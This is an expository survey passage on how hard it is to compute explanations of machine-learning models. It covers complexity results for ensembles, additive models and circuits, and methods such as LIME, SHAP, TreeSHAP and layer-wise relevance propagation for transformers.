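Explanations that are easy to compute for a single model can be hard to compute for a group of such models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) analyse ensembles, which combine the votes of several models and include random forests and boosted trees. On all four questions, ensembles of trees and ensembles of linear models fall in the same complexity classes that the table gives for neural networks. Combining several neural networks into an ensemble does not move them to a harder class. The difficulty of computing explanations therefore gives no reason to consider neural networks uniquely opaque, which agrees with Søgaard's conclusion that other large models share their opacity.

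The problems stay hard even when every member of the ensemble has a fixed, small size. Reducing the number of members helps with trees but not with linear models, where the problems are already hard with two members. For example, an ensemble might output 1 only if both of its members do. If one member outputs 1 when a weighted total is at least 1,000,000, and the other when the same total is at most 1,000,000, the ensemble outputs 1 only when the total is exactly 1,000,000. Subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to an exact target, can be written as a minimum-change question about this kind of ensemble.

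With a few trees, a computer can go through every combination of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, and the computer can easily work out the vote for each one and the number of changes needed to reach it. A hundred such trees have 10²⁰⁰ combinations, so the result about small ensembles is of limited use for boosted models, which often contain hundreds of trees.

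Generalised additive models use one curve per input and have a reputation for being readable. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) find in *Additive Models Explained* that how hard they are to explain computationally depends on the question, the kind of curve, and the values the inputs can take. If each input has a short list of possible values, a computer can try every value, record the highest and lowest points of each curve, and then proceed much as it would with a linear model. Finding minimum changes and minimum sufficient reasons is then in P, whatever produced the curves, but counting completions is #P-complete.

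For continuous inputs, the difficulty depends on the kind of curve. With splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomials, the minimum change and sufficient reason questions both stay in P. When each curve comes from its own neural network, as in neural additive models, or from boosted trees, the minimum change becomes NP-complete and sufficient reasons become at least as hard as anything in coNP. A reader can plot a curve with one input and see roughly where it is lowest, but a network can produce a narrow spike between two plotted points, and an exact answer has to allow for that. The difficulty therefore matters mainly to someone who needs a guarantee rather than a general impression.

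The pattern reverses when checking whether an input is *redundant*, meaning that changing it never affects the output, whatever the other inputs are. For additive models made of splines, this check is coNP-complete with discrete inputs but in P with continuous ones, probably because discrete inputs can produce only certain totals. An input with a small effect then matters only if some combination of the others comes close enough to the threshold, and finding that combination takes a search. The type of prediction can also matter. Computing Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution, is in P for spline models that predict a number and #P-complete for those that predict a class.

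### One output or the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, show that explaining one output is easier than explaining the whole model if the model is linear, but harder if it is a decision tree or neural network. They define a *global sufficient reason* as a set of inputs that settles the output in every case. For linear models, finding the minimum sufficient reason for one output is in P, but the global version is coNP-complete. For decision trees, the local version is NP-complete and the global one is in P. For neural networks, the global version is also easier, on the usual assumption that the complexity classes involved differ.

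The reversal happens because a minimal global sufficient reason is unique. It consists of exactly the inputs that can change the output, so a computer can check each input separately. In the three-input majority vote, it contains all three. A single output, however, can have several minimal explanations. At (1,1,1), any two of the three inputs guarantee the output, so there are three minimal explanations. Larger models can have exponentially many, of different sizes, and the computer has to search for the smallest.

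For a linear model, the hard part is determining whether an input ever affects the output. In the rule 10x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ ≥ 10, where each input is 0 or 1, the first two terms add up to 0, 10 or 20. Adding 1 never changes whether the total reaches 10, so x₃ is redundant. If the threshold were 11, x₃ would matter because it could raise a total of 10 to 11. With hundreds of large, irregular weights, determining whether an input matters requires searching through sums, as in the subset-sum example.

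The easily computed global explanation is often uninformative. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it can leave out an input only if that input is strictly redundant, so it may include nearly all of them. They study a looser version, in which the chosen inputs need to determine the output only with some minimum probability, such as 95%, averaged over cases.

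The averaging makes the search much easier. In the majority vote at (1,1,0), suppose each unfixed input is set by a coin flip. With nothing fixed, the output matches the original with probability 1/2. Fixing the third input at 0 lowers this to 1/4, because both of the others must then be 1. So adding an input to the explanation of a single output can make it worse, and a method that removes inputs one by one can miss a smaller explanation. Averaged over all eight cases, however, fixing the third input raises the probability of a match from 1/2 to 5/8. Bassan and Huang's team prove that fixing another input never lowers this average. If a fixed dataset stands in for the distribution of inputs, a computer can therefore find, in polynomial time, a global explanation from which no input can be dropped. This works for any model, including neural networks, while the corresponding problem for a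 single output remains NP-hard. The guarantee covers only the chosen dataset, so how well it applies to later inputs depends on how well the dataset represents them.

### Finding circuits

Circuit explanations identify parts inside the network rather than inputs. To test a proposed circuit, researchers hold the rest of the network at constant values, which they call *patching*, and compare the circuit's output with the full network's, usually on a sample of inputs. A guarantee for every input is much harder to get. Suppose again that a network is built from a logical formula, and that the proposed circuit always outputs 0. The circuit agrees with the network on every input only if the formula has no solution, so checking even this trivial circuit is as hard as any problem in coNP.

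Adolfi and colleagues (2025) found that many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable, including some that require only an approximate answer. They also proposed a modest goal, a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which a computer can find with few checks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place it at the lowest of four levels. They illustrate the levels with a toy network that has two binary inputs and six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ. The network combines all six with ⊕, so the duplicates cancel and the output is x₂.

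| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides matching the network | Example from the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | The first five components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | x₁, x₁⊕x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit is smaller | x₂ |

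The subset-minimal circuit and the smallest circuit share no components, although both reproduce the network perfectly. So finding a circuit from which no components can be removed doesn't show that it is the only one that works.

Weaker goals need fewer checks. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one component whose removal would break it. To find such a circuit, a computer can list the network's components in a fixed order and remove them from the front. The full network passes the test and the empty one fails, so removing one of the components along the way must break the circuit. The computer can find such a component by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 components. Repeatedly trying to remove each remaining component gives a locally minimal circuit, which breaks if any single component is removed, but this can take on the order of a million checks.

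Each check may itself take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the network's throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. They connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and give the pair to α-β-CROWN, a program that proves bounds on what a network can output. A similar construction covers patching by letting the parts outside the circuit take any values they could reach over a region of inputs, instead of one constant. In experiments on standard vision networks from the verification literature, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network under tiny changes to the input, whereas the new circuits came with a proof that they would stay within the tolerance throughout the region.

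The verifier succeeds here on a problem that is hard in the worst case, so the hardness theorems don't make provable circuits impossible in practice. But the benchmark networks are far smaller than a modern language model, and each proof covers only the inputs in its region.

### Assumptions after October 2026

If P equalled NP, every yes-or-no entry in the ranking would move to P and most of the gaps would disappear. P versus NP is still open. In his Computational Complexity blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists it among the problems that AI has not solved. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are therefore unchanged.

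In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the hypothesis that solving 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability with three variables in each clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, found by a Claude model, with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts solutions.

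ETH mattered because P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial methods, not slower ones that are still far faster than exhaustive search. Since a network can encode a 3-SAT formula with one input per variable, ETH implied that finding a minimum change takes time exponential in the number of inputs. That argument no longer works, but the bound may still be correct. As Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up subset sum, the problem encoded in the pair of linear models.

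Neither the theorems in the ranking table nor the comparison of 6-layer and 36-layer networks assumes ETH. But the comparison relies on a less familiar assumption from parameterised complexity, a field in which ETH had been a major source of evidence. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find k mutually connected nodes in a graph much faster than brute force, even for small k. Confidence in the comparison should therefore probably drop a little.

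The refutation won't make explanations faster to compute. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, which practical SAT solvers already use.

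## Explanations from inputs and outputs alone

The questions in the ranking table are hard because an exact answer has to cover every possible input. Most explanation tools instead estimate the answer from a limited number of queries. The most general ones use only inputs and outputs, so the same code can explain a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network.

*Permutation importance* is the simplest of these methods. It needs a trained model and a table of cases with known answers. To score input j, an analyst shuffles column j, so that each case gets some other case's value, and measures how much the error grows:

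importance of j = error with column j shuffled − error with the original data

If a model's house-price predictions are off by $20,000 on average, and by $50,000 after someone shuffles the floor areas among the houses, the importance of floor area is $30,000. This score summarizes the input's importance across the whole dataset, but only for that model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that an input can be important to one accurate model but not to another. They propose reporting the range of importance across all the well-performing models of a given kind. They applied this method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how much predictions of reoffending rely on race and sex, and suggest that the range can also give some information about proprietary models that outsiders can't run.

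### LIME

LIME explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, arguing that a method that treats every model as a black box could also explain classifiers that nobody had invented yet. It has four steps:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
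2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the model on all of them.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K parts and makes the weighted error, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. In one test, a support vector machine classified unseen newsgroup posts as about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed some of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This matched the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them about atheism.

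With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for one from an image network. It can only find explanations that can be expressed in terms of the parts it removes. Removing patches of an image, for instance, won't reveal that a model labels sepia photographs "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case.

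### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies his idea to models by treating the inputs as the players and the output as the payoff. An input's share is the average change in the output when that input joins the others, over all the orders in which they could join.

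If each input is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the function f = 3a + b + 2ab outputs 0 with neither input, 3 with a alone, 1 with b alone and 6 with both. If a joins first, it adds 3 and b then adds 3. If b joins first, it adds 1 and a then adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, the share of a is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and the share of b is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The shares sum to the output, 6.

With M inputs, the share of input i is

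φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

SHAP owes much of its popularity to a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* objects that the theorem also needs symmetry, meaning that inputs with the same effects get the same shares. The objection seems right, because a rule that always added b before a would meet all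 three conditions but give shares of 5 and 1 in the example.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values under a particular choice of weights. A copy of the input with s of its M parts present gets the weight (M − 1)/[C(M,s)·s·(M − s)], where C(M,s) is the number of ways to choose s parts. The weight is infinite for the complete input and for the empty one, so the linear model has to match the original model's output exactly on both. This version, KernelSHAP, runs on any model.

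### What generality costs

Each extra input doubles the number of sets, and 50 inputs have about 10¹⁵ sets. KernelSHAP therefore samples some of the sets and returns an estimate.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so explanation methods have to substitute a value for it. Enouen and Liu (2025) describe three common choices in *InstaSHAP*: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the data without regard to the other inputs, and values that are plausible given the inputs still present. The choice can change the answer completely. If the reference point in the example is a = 1, b = 0 instead of zero for both, a is already at its reference value and gets 0, while b gets 3. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. If the average is the reference, height gets a share of zero for a person of average height, however much the model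 relies on it.

Drawing values without regard to the other inputs produces unnatural cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Permutation importance has the same problem. The training data contained no such cases, yet the model's outputs for them count towards the explanation. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give an example where all the data lie on a ring and the output clearly depends on both coordinates. The SHAP value of one coordinate is still zero at every point of the ring, because the function's values off the ring cancel that coordinate's effect. An analyst who averaged the SHAP values would discard it. Their remedy works by using more artificial cases. They shuffle every column before computing the SHAP values, and a small average then does show that the input has little effect.

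Plausible values avoid the unnatural cases but can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model computes 3a and doesn't use c, but c always equals a in the data and both average zero. At a = c = 1, knowing either input reveals the other, so they split the output of 3 equally and each gets 1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that results vary so much between set-ups that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning.

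### TreeSHAP

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes TreeSHAP, a shortcut for computing exact SHAP values for tree ensembles. When a tree tests an absent input, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. If a model has 50 inputs but the path to a certain leaf tests only six, the other 44 can't affect whether a case reaches that leaf, so only 2⁶ = 64 sets of inputs matter there, instead of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵). TreeSHAP avoids listing those 64 sets by keeping one running total for each possible number of present inputs as it moves down the tree, which is all the Shapley formula needs. The running time for one tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth. The ensemble's output is a sum over trees, so its Shapley values are also sums, and 500 trees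 take about 500 times as long as one.

An earlier version of the paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), reported building the fast algorithm into XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. It also found that the older importance scores for trees could fall when an input's true effect rose.

TreeSHAP is fast because it uses the tree's structure, so it doesn't work on other types of model. A dense neural network, for example, has no paths that depend on only six inputs. For networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed passing contributions backwards through the layers, much as relevance propagation does, but the result is only approximate.

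### When methods disagree

Gradient times input is the slope method that gave scores of +5 and −3 for the six-weight network. For f = 3a + b + 2ab at a = b = 1, the slope is 3 + 2b = 5 for a and 1 + 2a = 3 for b. Both inputs are 1, so the scores are also 5 and 3, compared with SHAP's 4 and 2. The gradient times input scores sum to 8, although the output is 6, because the method counts the shared term 2ab in full for each input, while SHAP splits it equally.

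LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the copies. Suppose it uses each of the four combinations once and multiplies a copy's weight by q for each input removed. The coefficients are then 3 + 2/(1 + q) and 1 + 2/(1 + q). With equal weights (q = 1), they are 4 and 2, the same as the Shapley values. As q approaches zero, they approach 5 and 3.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, argues that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each method satisfies different axioms. That is true of the scores by themselves, but a user with a specific question can still choose the wrong attribution. If the question is how far the output would fall without b, the answer is 3, not SHAP's 2.

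Such conflicts are common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The team then compared six methods on tables, text and images. On a recurrent network that classified news, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On an image network, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that scored single pixels was 0.001. Methods also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, a linear model. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

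### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that, for some questions, attributions can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that sums a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

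A simple case shows why the theorem holds. A model has one input, currently 0, and the baseline is 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(0) − f(1). Model A follows f(x) = x up to x = 0.2, then falls linearly to −1 at x = 1. Model B is f(x) = −x throughout. Both models output 0 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1, so both get an attribution of 1. But a small increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's, and someone who has only the attribution can't tell which model they have.

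The theorem needs three conditions. The input must be able to vary around its present value, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain pairs like A and B. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not. Under these conditions, any rule for telling two kinds of local behaviour apart from the attribution satisfies

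specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, specificity and sensitivity are the rule's minimum probabilities of being correct about models of each kind. A coin flip scores ½ on both, so it reaches the limit.

Training might never produce models like A, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and querying the model directly instead. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too fast, about 20,000 queries detect sensitivity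 more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

Enouen and Liu reply that SHAP measures a height, how much an input contributes relative to the average, while tests of this kind treat it as a slope. They prove that SHAP values are enough to answer any question about a model if and only if the model's inputs don't interact. As a practical check, they suggest that SHAP is generally trustworthy on a dataset if a generalised additive model can match the black box's accuracy there. On bird photographs, the additive model fell far short.

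Models A and B have only one input and therefore no interactions, yet SHAP fails to distinguish them. The two results are compatible because Enouen and Liu assume that the user has SHAP values for a range of input values. At x = 0.1, the attribution is 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which distinguishes the models. But comparing each model's outputs at 0 and 0.1 would also distinguish them, without SHAP.

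Decision trees have this problem too. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone left open. They prove that no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but that SHAP becomes informative once the depth has a known limit. Two kinds of explanation are informative for trees of any depth: the nearest case with a different output, and a rule that holds without exception. These closely resemble the minimum change and the sufficient reason of the previous section, which are hard to compute for large ensembles and networks. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations that are easier to compute helpful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm,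 but not for decisions that someone may want to contest. LIME helped with debugging in the newsgroup example by suggesting a fault that could then be confirmed in the training data.

Others have tried to repair the methods. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds failures in models with yes-or-no inputs too, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) offers corrected scores.

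### Language models

SHAP and LIME explain a single number, such as a classifier's score. To apply them to a language model, which may write a page of text, someone has to decide what counts as an input and how to turn the text into a number.

Attributing an output to individual tokens can take many queries, because a prompt can contain thousands of tokens. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes grouping them into phrases, sentences or paragraphs as one of the main ways to save queries. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, using at most 1,000 altered versions of each prompt. That covers 3% of the possible sentence combinations for a 15-sentence prompt, but only 0.006% for a 24-sentence prompt. For long contexts, *TracLLM* (2025) scores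 large blocks of text, keeps the highest-scoring ones and divides them further until each block is a single passage.

The output raises a different problem. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees of Shapley values assume a fixed output, and they examine which guarantees survive in different implementations. A common solution is to keep the original answer and measure how probable it remains as parts of the prompt disappear:

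v(S) = Σ log P(yₜ | S, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here S is the part of the prompt that remains and yₜ is token t of the original answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) holds the answer fixed in this way, but tests the method on only seven prompts, with small models such as Llama-3.2-1B. The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

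Holding the answer fixed also hides some of the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt mentions a penicillin allergy and the answer is "Avoid amoxicillin because of the penicillin allergy". Removing the sentence about the allergy might lower the probability of "Avoid" from 0.8 to 0.1, a drop of 2.1 in log probability. It might lower the probability of "penicillin" only from 0.95 to 0.90, a drop of 0.05 in log probability, because the earlier words of the answer already make it likely. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, computes separate Shapley values for each output token, which gives a table of inputs by outputs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also treats earlier parts of the answer as inputs to later ones, which would trace "penicillin" back to "amoxicillin" and from there to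 the prompt.

These methods run on current language models, but with a weaker theoretical basis than they had for tables. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. Removing sentences creates unnatural prompts, just as shuffling a table's columns creates unnatural cases. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids the sampling by computing exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a token from stored examples whose context resembles the current one. The values therefore explain the language model only as far as the two models agree.

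## Relevance propagation rebuilt for each architecture

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output score back through a network to its inputs. It relies on the structure of neural networks much as TreeSHAP relies on the structure of trees. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers, and researchers have since adapted it to recurrent networks, graph networks, transformers and Mamba, which each needed new rules.

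### Passing the score back

LRP calls a unit's part of the output score its *relevance*. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit j has activation aⱼ and feeds unit k through the weight wⱼₖ, the basic rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] · Rₖ

The inner sum runs over all the units that feed k. The shares of each Rₖ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Samek and colleagues compare this *conservation* to Kirchhoff's laws, by which the current flowing into a junction equals the current leaving it. In practice, any biases (constant terms) in the network absorb some relevance, and so does ε, a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

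Suppose a network has the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 0

y = 2h₁ + h₂ = 6

The whole output came from h₁, so h₁ receives a relevance of 6. x₁ supplied 1 of h₁'s value of 3 and x₂ supplied 2, so x₁ receives a relevance of 2 and x₂ receives 4.

Gradient times input gives the same scores here, because the slope of the output is 2 for both inputs. According to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), it matches relevance propagation only under the basic rule with ε = 0, in networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs and max pooling.

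In deep networks, LRP usually departs from the basic rule because the gradients are noisy. Samek and colleagues fed an image classifier video frames of a man lifting a barbell, and the gradient changed much faster than the output. The γ-rule reduces this noise by replacing each weight w with w + γ·max(0, w), which favours positive contributions. With the inputs swapped to x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, h₂ is 1, the sum of contributions of +2 and −1. The basic rule divides its relevance of 1 into +2 and −1, whereas the γ-rule with γ = 1 divides it into +1.33 and −0.33.

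LRP needs only one pass back through the network. In a speed test on VGG-16, a convolutional network, it produced 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion. It did better in the pixel-flipping test on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, and Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to VGG-16's standard pooling layers.

### Gates in recurrent networks

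An LSTM multiplies signals by gates, which breaks conservation when relevance is computed as gradient times input. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the output is 2. The gradient of the output is 4 with respect to the gate and 0.5 with respect to the signal. Gradient times input therefore assigns 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the gate and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the signal, for a total of 4, twice the output.

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule for such products. The rule, later known as signal-take-all, assigns the full 2 to the signal and nothing to the gate. It gave better results than a related gradient method on an LSTM that sorted sentences into five grades of sentiment.

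*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compared several ways of dividing the relevance and found that signal-take-all worked best for standard LSTMs. However, it failed in a small game where coins earned a reward only after the player had collected a moneybag. Only the rules that passed some relevance through the gate detected the moneybag. The network may have used the moneybag only to open a gate for the coins, in which case a rule that assigns no relevance to gates would miss it.

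More general methods can have such problems too. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* also tested occlusion, which gave inconsistent results on a toy task using an LSTM with a single hidden unit.

### Attention maps

Attention weights can be a poor guide to a transformer's output, even though they specify how much each position takes from the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the main objection to treating them as explanations, which is that very different weights can lead to almost the same prediction. For example, if two tokens both have the value 3, their weighted average is 3 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an attention map can be one plausible explanation without being the only one, and proposed testing whether a given pattern is plausible for the model.

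A single layer's map also leaves out what the other layers do. *Attention rollout* combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices:

Ã = Π (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I) / 2

Here A⁽ˡ⁾ holds the attention weights of layer l, and the identity matrix I represents what each position keeps in its residual stream. Suppose that in both layers of a small transformer, the second token attends to the first with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while the first token attends only to itself. Averaging with I changes the second token's weights to 0.4 on the first token and 0.6 on itself. After two layers, the first token's share of the second position is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

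That share stays at 0.64 whichever output a user asks about, and even if the first token's value vector is zero. Rollout also ignores the MLPs. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested rollout on Llama 2 by deleting tokens from Wikipedia text, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better. Rollout scored −3.49, worse than the −0.07 from assigning relevance at random. A version that weights the attention by its gradient scored 9.79, so attention weights can be useful when combined with information about the particular output.

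### Rules for transformers

Transformers contain several operations that LRP's basic rule didn't cover. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads but didn't propagate relevance all the way back to the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient-based explanations were unreliable.

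Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. With gradient times input, the contributions therefore nearly cancel and the relevance disappears. *XAI for Transformers* solves this problem by treating the divisor as a constant. It also treats the attention weights as constants, which amounts to the signal-take-all rule for LSTMs. This version of LRP is called CP-LRP.

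AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the rule for normalisation but also passes relevance to the attention weights. Suppose a position mixes two values, 4 and −4, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The result is 3 − 1 = 2. If its relevance is also 2, CP-LRP gives 3 to the first value and −1 to the second. AttnLRP splits each amount equally between the value and its weight, so the first value and its weight get 1.5 each, and the second value and its weight get −0.5 each.

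The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax, the function that turns raw matching scores zᵢ into weights sᵢ that add up to 1. AttnLRP uses the rule

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · ( R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ) )

Matching scores of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The first score receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.82 of the relevance, and the second receives none. The remaining 0.18 stays with the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs.

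On Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 10.93 in the Wikipedia test, ahead of CP-LRP at 7.85. Its biggest advantage was on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model whose router contains another softmax. In a question-answering test on Mixtral, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was in the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5, which has ordinary attention layers and no experts, the figures were 94% and 91%. This test assumes that the model relied on the words of the correct answer, which may not be true.

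For an image transformer, most of AttnLRP's improvement over the original CP-LRP came from using the γ-rule to reduce noise, not from the new treatment of attention. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the basic rule in its linear layers and 6.06 with the γ-rule. AttnLRP, which also used the γ-rule, scored 6.19.

LRP also produces relevance scores for units inside the network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a unit that was most active on text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this unit off and amplified another that they had linked to sweets. The model then placed ice bears among the "sugary treats of the candy store". This intervention is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because it tested how the units affect the model's output.

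### The best rule depends on the model

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer rules on sentences where the model had to predict a singular or plural verb. The correct form depends on the verb's subject, so a good explanation should rank the subject highly. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit, a different method, splits the final residual stream into what each layer added.

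| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Not available | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

All three models are transformers, yet AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama and only third on GPT-2. The plain gradient tied for first place on BERT but was barely better than chance on Llama. Arras, Puri and colleagues could not explain the differences. They left ALTI-Logit out of the BERT tests because it would have needed a substantial redesign to work with a model that normalises its vectors after attention instead of before it and is trained to fill in gaps.

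AttnLRP also has a theoretical weakness, which is that its relevance scores can depend on the order of calculation even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, equal splitting gives the 2 and the 3 a relevance of 6 each and the 4 a relevance of 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the 2 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Splitting the output among all three factors at once would give each of them 8 in either case, but a network that multiplies two numbers at a time has no single step containing all three. You, Zeng and colleagues suggest propagating relevance through larger blocks as a possible remedy.

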